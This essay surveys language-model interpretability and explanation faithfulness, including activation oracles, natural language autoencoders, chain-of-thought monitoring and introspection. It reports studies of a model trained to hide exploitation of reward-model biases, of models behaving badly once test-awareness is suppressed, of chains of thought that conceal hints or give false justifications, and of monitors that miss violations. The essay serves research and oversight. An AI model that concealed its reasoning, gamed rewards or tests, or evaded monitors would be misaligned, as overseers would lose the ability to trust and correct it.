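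The model that makes the predictions can also share the labelling model's assumptions, and then the two will agree on a label that a person would read differently. A label written from passages describes what activates a feature, not what the feature then does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. Features evidently differ in whether they can be used to steer the model, and a label based on passages alone wouldn't show that difference.

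### Asking questions about activations

If language models can label features, they might also be able to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to do this. An *activation oracle* takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and writes an answer. It learns from examples whose answers the trainers know, such as activations from a conversation whose instructions they wrote.

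In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model to play *Taboo*, a game in which it gives hints about a secret word, in this case "tree", without using it. The oracle could identify both the purpose of the game and the secret word from the model's activations. Oracles also worked on tasks quite unlike those they were trained on, and they improved consistently as the researchers added more kinds of training data, such as examples of predicting the text around an activation.

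Of these methods, this one comes closest to dialogue. A doctor could ask whether the model is treating the patient as high-risk, then ask another question. But activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could answer correctly by reconstructing the text and drawing on that, as any reader of the conversation could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. It recommends better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions, but expects the biggest gains to come from a better basic training task, which nobody has yet found.

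An oracle's answer can also contain ideas that came from the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently explained that "C4YOURSELF" was meant to be a memorable brand name, which had nothing to do with the case. They admit that their simple training method probably made both problems worse.

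### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted descriptions that didn't depend on a question or on known answers. Their *natural language autoencoder* uses two altered copies of the model they want to study:

1. They take an activation h from the original model.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, turns h into a few short paragraphs of text, z.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation.
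4. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor on the same examples.

The aim is to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. A sparse autoencoder has the same basic aim, but this method replaces the list of feature strengths with English. The researchers score the result by how much of the variation between activations it recovers. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

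This formula doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some produced garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore started both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

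However, the summaries bring in another model's assumptions. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage, so the verbalizer started out imitating Claude's guesses. The round trip doesn't fully correct for this, because it tests whether a copy of the same model can recover the activation from the text, and that copy has the model's knowledge, which a human reader may lack.

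One experiment shows that the text can be linked to the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

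Here a person changed the model's output by editing a sentence, whereas Kim and colleagues' TCAV method gave a doctor no way to correct a network that she saw was giving too much weight to aneurysms. But the edit worked on one position in one poem, often produced clumsy lines, and left the model's weights unchanged.

The method has also helped find a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They therefore suspected a mistake in the training data, and found examples with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

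The explanations also contain many false statements. One describes a phrase about "wearing my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the text. The general theme is usually right, but the details are less reliable. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty may mention a historical record that the passage doesn't. Statements that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. Statements about the model's thinking are harder to check than statements about the text, which people can compare with the text itself.

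Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check the explanations against other evidence. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that gave 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

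### The auditing test

The most demanding test was a game in which an AI agent investigated a model with a hidden motivation. Researchers had trained this model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

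The agent could talk to the model and use various tools. To win, it had to discover that the model behaved oddly because it knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Listing the behaviours was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new method, but without access to the training data, won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without the method won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

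That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the agent still failed in more than 85% of its attempts. Another language model judged the results, using a marking guide that the researchers had changed so that evidence from inside the model would count. The change was reasonable, since the earlier guide favoured evidence from training data, but it helped the new method. The method also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. Agents that could search the original documents often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the new method gave them no benefit.

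The layer mattered too. Activations from just before the middle of the model revealed the hidden motivation, while those from two-thirds of the way through revealed specific biases but not the reason for them. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation, so reading every activation is impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens. For a long conversation, the auditor has to choose which parts to read.

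Anthropic also uses the method to see whether a model suspects it is being tested. The method's explanations showed signs of this on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a conversation if any of 50 randomly chosen positions showed a sign, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On one test, they found less suspicion this way than the model had openly expressed.

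### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's "workspace" paper of July 2026 introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a method that needs less compute and has a much smaller vocabulary. It turns the activations in a middle layer into a list of words they seem to represent. In the Dallas example, a good readout would include "Texas" before the model produces "Austin".

A Jacobian is a table of rates. Each entry gives the amount by which one output would change if one input rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over a large number of positions in text, which gives one fixed table J for each layer. In outline, the calculation is

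word scores = J · h

so reading an activation takes one multiplication and no generated text. The table also contains no second language model that could make up a story. But a list of words doesn't show how they relate. "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" could belong to a correct chain of reasoning or to a confused one, and the reader has to supply the connection.

The average can also be misleading, because some positions contribute very noisy rates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and combines the tables with learned weights, mostly to discard clusters with poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests it was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

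### Why two teams changed course

By late 2025, many researchers had become disappointed with efforts to reverse-engineer networks piece by piece. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 1 December (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The team wrote that complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach and that they would work on more immediate safety problems. In their approach, which they call *pragmatic interpretability*, researchers pick a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

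The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It mostly measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, but later decided that it had learned little from this. Nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features were useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative, and several went badly. The team had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results were also poor for *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

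Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour and found none, because the model had become good at recognising tests. They then compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, took the difference as the direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then behaved badly in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, a more complex method, did no better despite years of work on them.

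Nanda and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. When the question is known, they prefer to collect examples and build a tool to answer it. That seems right for well-defined questions, but people often need an explanation because they don't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about the Russian answers, where it's hard to imagine what question would have led anyone to the cause.

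Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had previously aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic research on how models think.

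His reasons are more about urgency than failure. Models had broken rules, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people could learn less by reading it. Both reasons make reading activations more important, but they leave less time for methods that might take ten years to work.

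### The case for full understanding

The practical methods are good at finding faults but poor at showing that none remain. When an auditor fails to find a hidden motivation, the model may have none, or the auditor may have looked at the wrong layer. The 1990s pneumonia researchers rejected neural networks because of a similar worry. A complete account of a model's mechanisms would let someone check for hidden faults systematically. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says that such an account, if researchers ever achieved it, would also let them switch off the parts of a model responsible for deception, or watch for deception while the model runs.

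Another argument is that useful tasks are a poor guide to important discoveries. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and pursuing only plans that would work within ten years. Other commenters reply that most progress comes from smaller steps. Newton is also an unrepresentative example, since plenty of curiosity-driven research leads nowhere. But the objection has some force if an entire field chooses its research by usefulness.

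*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that scores on practical tasks tend to crowd out understanding. Researchers have to show that a method beats simpler ones that never look inside the model, so they keep the methods that perform best on the task, whether or not those methods explain anything. Its example of a method that fails is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a statement, and the verbalizer may have invented it. This judgment is too harsh, since the method led researchers to faulty training data. Nanda and colleagues also count finding a model's hidden goal as a practical task, and researchers can hardly do that without some understanding. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both weaknesses, and sparse autoencoders are less able to invent things because they only perform simple calculations on the activations.

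In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that fully understanding neural networks may be much easier than the field had assumed. He had helped popularise the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and now thinks he misread the evidence. He now says the neuron for cats and cars responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline that both share. Fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation. If he is right, the neuron had a single meaning, which researchers missed because they described the pictures by the objects in them.

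His preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. He estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) have one main function, and roughly 7% have two. The 2023 OpenAI project, which he started, had found only about 2% of neurons readable. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that these figures measure different things, so they don't show a jump from 2% to 90%, but he still considers the work important.

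Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Cammarata counts these as offshoots of one job. The links make sense to a person who knows what "DIY" stands for, but someone who had only the label "iy" would not predict that the neuron responds to "do it yourself". The promised technical paper would be more convincing if it tested whether the labels predict how neurons respond to text that the person or program writing the labels had not seen.

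## When a model explains itself, is the explanation true?

Reading a model's activations takes special tools and access to the model, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and the reply usually sounds sensible. MYCIN could only print rules it was using. A language model has learned from human writing what a good reason for almost any answer sounds like, so it can give a reason that played no part in its answer. More everyday knowledge makes these false explanations harder to detect, because a model with little of it would often give implausible reasons.

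### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains the best-known example. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Using circuit tracing, they found that the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together these give 95.

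The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school, where you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic without writing anything down. Training doesn't force the model's explanations to match how it calculates.

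The evidence for the last-digit calculation is good. The same features were active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with features for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. But Anthropic admits that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model could have done some carrying that the method missed.

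The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because it can be a request for proof that the answer is right or for an account of what the model did. The school method shows that the answer is 95, which is what a pupil checking homework would want, but it is false as an account of what the model did. The inaccuracy hardly matters for a sum, which anyone can check, but it matters a lot for a refused loan, where the applicant may have only the explanation to go on.

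### Reasoning written before the answer

The model explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought is generated before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it could be how the model actually reaches the answer.

Anthropic found that Claude's explanations of its own reasoning are sometimes true. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the features the researchers traced matched this explanation. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed in one attempt to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any real calculation.

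In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine, which is actually about 0.76. It then multiplied by 5 and arrived at the user's answer. A reader would think the model had checked the user's work, but it had started from the user's answer and worked backwards. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently led to those instead. In the square-root problem, it got the right value whatever they suggested.

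These were artificial problems, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. Anthropic also says that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. Most research on faithfulness therefore uses an easier test that doesn't require looking inside the model.

### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this test for modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A typical version has four steps:

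1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert would choose C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Comparing the first two steps shows that the hint changed the answer, so an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out something important. But some answers switch by chance, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If 230 out of 1,000 answers move to the hinted option, but 30 would have moved there without a hint, then the hint caused only about 200 of the switches. For the other 30, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate.

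Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on prompts that contained hints. In one kind of hint, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). Such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models argued plausibly for the wrong options without mentioning the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a later study of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some of them wrote that they saw no hint in the question, even though the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

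The most quoted figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) also describes a follow-up in which the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers. A false justification is worse than an omission, because a reader who noticed a gap might ask about it.

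Newer measurements vary a lot. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with public weights and found that they mentioned their hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the language model that judged the explanations accepted a broader range of statements as mentioning the hint.

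Rates from different studies should not be compared, because they differed by 36 points for what is nominally the same model. The higher numbers in 2026 than in 2025 therefore don't show that models became more honest. Comparisons within a study are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints significantly more often than ordinary ones, even after allowing for false positives. The paper suggests this may be because developers reward reasoning models by fixed rules, such as whether the answer is right, but this could not be checked without technical documentation for some of the models.

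*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines models whose thinking text and final answer diverge. Someone who reads only the answer can miss an influence that appears in the thinking text.

Planted hints are also unusual, so they don't show how often models give false reasons in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no hints. It asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a sensible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments must have been made to fit the answer. This happened in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, the same Claude model that left out 75% of the hints it used. The two tests detect different faults, and a good model can avoid contradicting itself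 rather easily, but the 75% figure clearly doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's explanations are false.

### Does leaving out the hint make an explanation false?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the hint can influence the written steps, which can then lead to the answer. Suppose a remark that an expert would choose C leads the model to write about a drug interaction it had overlooked, and the model chooses C because of that interaction. The explanation omits the remark but gives a real reason for the choice. According to Exame, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were rated faithful by other measures.

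People leave out most causes when they explain something, as Miller's survey found, and nobody calls them liars for it. This is a good objection to calling a model's explanation false because it omits a cause. But whether an omission is acceptable depends on the question. If a doctor asks why the model now recommends C when it recommended B a minute ago, the answer is that the expert's remark changed its recommendation, and the drug interaction is only part of the explanation. The doctor would especially want to know about the remark if the expert was wrong.

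Another test is to change a step in the chain of thought. If the final answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning which rarely affects the answer may be made up or written for show. The test is imperfect because a model might have two good routes to an answer, as with Dallas and Austin, and changing one would not change the result.

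### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth reading

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from most of the large AI companies, concede that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. They still think it is valuable for catching misbehaviour.

Models sometimes need to write out their reasoning to solve a problem. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each new word passes through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation has more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model can't do it in one pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does when multiplying long numbers on paper. So on hard enough tasks, the text must contain at least some of the information the model used. People may not be able to understand that text, although models trained on human text tend to use words in the ordinary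 way.

The other reason is habit. Models often write more than they need to, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final result and not the reasoning, so the training doesn't directly push models to make their reasoning look respectable.

In the hint experiments, a model can use a hint without writing anything about it, because following a hint doesn't take a long calculation. Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model must write from what it tends to write. A low score on such questions is weak evidence about a task that takes hours of planning. But it is a serious concern for someone refused a loan, because a model could easily make that decision without much reasoning.

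For safety work, many researchers now ask about *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it writes and does. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores this by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the good cases. In the experiments, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than those that had access only to its actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

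In a later test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, however, a monitor did worse when it could read the model's reasoning. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the worse result. The written reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

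*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measures that are easier to apply. A language model rates each chain for *legibility* (how easy it is to follow) and *coverage* (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The ratings can show when reasoning becomes garbled or too short, but they can't detect a false explanation that is clear and complete, such as Claude's description of carrying the 1.

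Training can make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its own output. In the standard notation this is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the chain C. If a reader starts out undecided between two answers and is 90% sure after reading, the chain has provided about 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor. It also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models without that problem. But information about the answer isn't the same as its cause. Claude's backwards calculation of the cosine told readers exactly what its answer would be.

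Like Anthropic, OpenAI has found that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

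If models write down less of their reasoning, it would help if they could report on it when asked. This requires *introspection*, meaning that what a model says about its internal state depends on that state and not just on what such statements usually sound like.

A simple case is when a model states that it doesn't know something. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. Anthropic found that features for "can't answer" are active by default, and that other features suppress them when the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan's. When Anthropic artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. Its admission of ignorance therefore depended on whether those features were active.

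Whether the model tried to answer depended more on familiarity with a name than on knowledge of the person's work. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognised, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it responded that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might do this and asked whether it detected an added concept and, if so, what it was. The model had to report the change before it had written anything that could give the concept away. Claude Opus 4.1, one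 of the best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when he added the concept at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials with no added concept, it never reported one.

Twenty percent is far above chance, given the number of possible concepts, but a person who relied on such reports would get nothing useful four times out of five. Naming the right concept is also weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, because adding the pattern for "bread" to a model's activations makes it more likely to write "bread" anyway. A model that has said yes for whatever reason may then name the right concept without any introspection. The yes is therefore the more important part of the answer. Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found that the added patterns did not simply make the model agree with everything.

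Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large models whose weights are public. These models could also detect that something had changed, but they were unreliable at identifying what it was, and often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". Detecting a change without identifying it would be useful as an alarm, but explaining a decision requires much more.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how introspection can produce a false explanation. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer depended on a real internal state, as introspection requires,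 but its account of what had happened was wrong.

None of these models had been trained to introspect. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about themselves whose answers the researchers could find by experiment. The questions covered what a feature responds to, how altering certain activations would change the output, and which parts of the input had influenced an answer. With tens of thousands of examples, the models learned to answer new questions of these kinds. They generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

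This training differs from ordinary training on human explanations because it rewards the model for describing its own behavior accurately. To check whether a hint affected an answer, the researchers can remove the hint and run the question again. A bank could do the same with the refused loan. It could ask its model whether a longer time at the same address would have changed the decision, then run the altered file. The bank would still need to spot-check the model's answers, since a wrong one would sound just as fluent, and someone would have to think of asking about the address.

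## Can people and machines question and correct each other in explanatory dialogue?

In a conversation, a surprising answer can prompt a question that nobody had thought to ask, such as whether a loan applicant's address mattered. This is one reason many researchers want explanations to be dialogues. People who use explanations at work have also asked for dialogue.

### What practitioners wanted

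For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers working on financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP at work. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

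Twenty-five of the interviewees disliked being unable to have a conversation with an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. They wanted to treat a model as "another colleague" and ask it to explain a decision. When the interviewers asked what explanations lacked, 24 brought up dialogue on their own. Their unprompted answers are better evidence than agreement with a leading question, but like the doctors in the 1981 survey on expert systems, they were describing something they had never used.

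Most respondents wanted a system that needs no commands, reports how accurate its explanations are and remembers earlier questions. None of the five main requirements would let a doctor change the model. A system that met them all could therefore explain a mistake clearly and still keep making it, which would not be very satisfactory.

### From a question to a calculation

Several of the same researchers went on to build such a system. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a program that answers questions about any model that sorts rows of a table into classes. Suppose a doctor asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

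1. A language model translates the question into a small formal language, roughly filter(age > 30), change(BMI, +10), predict.
2. A separate program runs these operations on the patients' data and the diabetes model.
3. The system puts the results into a prewritten template.

The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients with their current BMI, and for 69.9% with the higher BMI. If the doctor then asks which features matter most "for these people", another operation looks up the last filter, so the doctor doesn't have to repeat the age limit.

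The language model never writes the answer, so it can't invent a reason, but it can misread the question. On rephrased test questions about three datasets, the best version produced exactly the right translation between 63.5% and 76.8% of the time. When a question combined operations in a way that was missing from its training data, this fell to between 24.1% and 51.2%. After a misreading, the doctor would get a true answer to a different question. Each templated reply restates the group it covers ("age greater than 30"), so a doctor who meant a different group can notice the mistake.

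When a question calls for feature attributions, TalkToModel also has to choose a method. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, then adds small random changes to the features that each one ranks highest. For the top k features it calculates

average of |f(x) − f(x + noise in the top k features)|

where f(x) is the model's prediction for the patient. It adds up the results for k = 1, 2 and so on, up to half the features, and uses the method with the highest total. If LIME ranks glucose first and SHAP ranks age first, and noise in glucose moves the prediction more than noise in age does, LIME gains an advantage. This finds the best of five candidates, which may still not be very good.

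Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that shows similar information in tabs and charts. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five questions with each tool and could mark a question as impossible to determine.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
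| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Health workers got about 79% of questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Among health workers, 73% said they would rather use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine learning group. One person in the machine learning group preferred to look at the data directly.

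These are large differences, but the answers were easy to look up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer, so a better layout might have removed much of the gap. The study shows that people can find facts about a model faster by asking for them, but it didn't test whether those facts help anyone notice when the model is wrong.

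### Does conversation improve decisions?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that kind of test with 306 people. For each of ten loan applications, participants made a decision, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The system was right 70% of the time. One group got the advice alone. The others also got explanations from five methods, including SHAP, through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces. One chat offered fixed questions as buttons. Another also pointed participants back to the factors they had used in their first decision. The third used GPT-4 to answer questions typed in ordinary English.

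| | Final accuracy | Agreed with the system | Kept their own right answer when the system was wrong | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat with reminders | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. In every group, people would have done better by accepting all the advice. Explanations of any kind made people much more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. People who chatted with GPT-4 did this significantly more often than those who used the dashboard. Each person had only about three chances to resist bad advice, so the individual percentages are rough, but the pattern across the groups is clear.

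He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between conversation and the dashboard, so their tests hardly support the abstract's claim that conversation improved both. When they asked people to name the three most important features, the GPT-4 group's choices matched the SHAP ranking significantly worse than those of the other groups with explanations.

He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people given a fluent explanation think they understand more than they do. This fits the results, though the experiment didn't isolate it. People who spend an hour discussing a system's advice may also become reluctant to reject it. Conversations seem to add very little to the accuracy of decisions, as was found earlier for one-way explanations.

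In the loan study, the system answered people's questions but was not designed to ask what they knew or why they disagreed. A participant who spotted a mistake had no way to get the system to reconsider.

### Who asks for clarification?

People build common ground by checking it as they talk, and researchers can count how often a language model does this. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, define three *grounding acts*:

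- A *clarification* checks what the other person meant ("Do you mean the daily dose?").
- An *acknowledgment* shows understanding ("I see").
- A *follow-up* asks for more on something already understood ("How long has she been taking it?").

Putting "OK" in front of a question helps tell the two kinds apart. If the result sounds odd, the question is probably a clarification.

In one study, researchers took conversations in which people taught English, gave emotional support or asked for donations. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human expert's to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up or a clarification. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages were follow-ups and 3.1% were clarifications, compared with 10.8% and zero for GPT-3.5.

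Part of the cause seems to be preference training, in which developers train a model to give the kind of answer raters choose. In one widely used dataset, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained a small model on these preferences, its grounding acts matched the human ones less and less. This makes sense if raters judge one reply at a time, because a question looks worse than an answer even when it would lead to a better answer one turn later.

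Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions only partly helped. Follow-ups then made up 42.3% of its messages, a far higher share than for the human supporters, but they still often came at the wrong moments.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and these conversations were simulated. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared records of real people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They report that language models are three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

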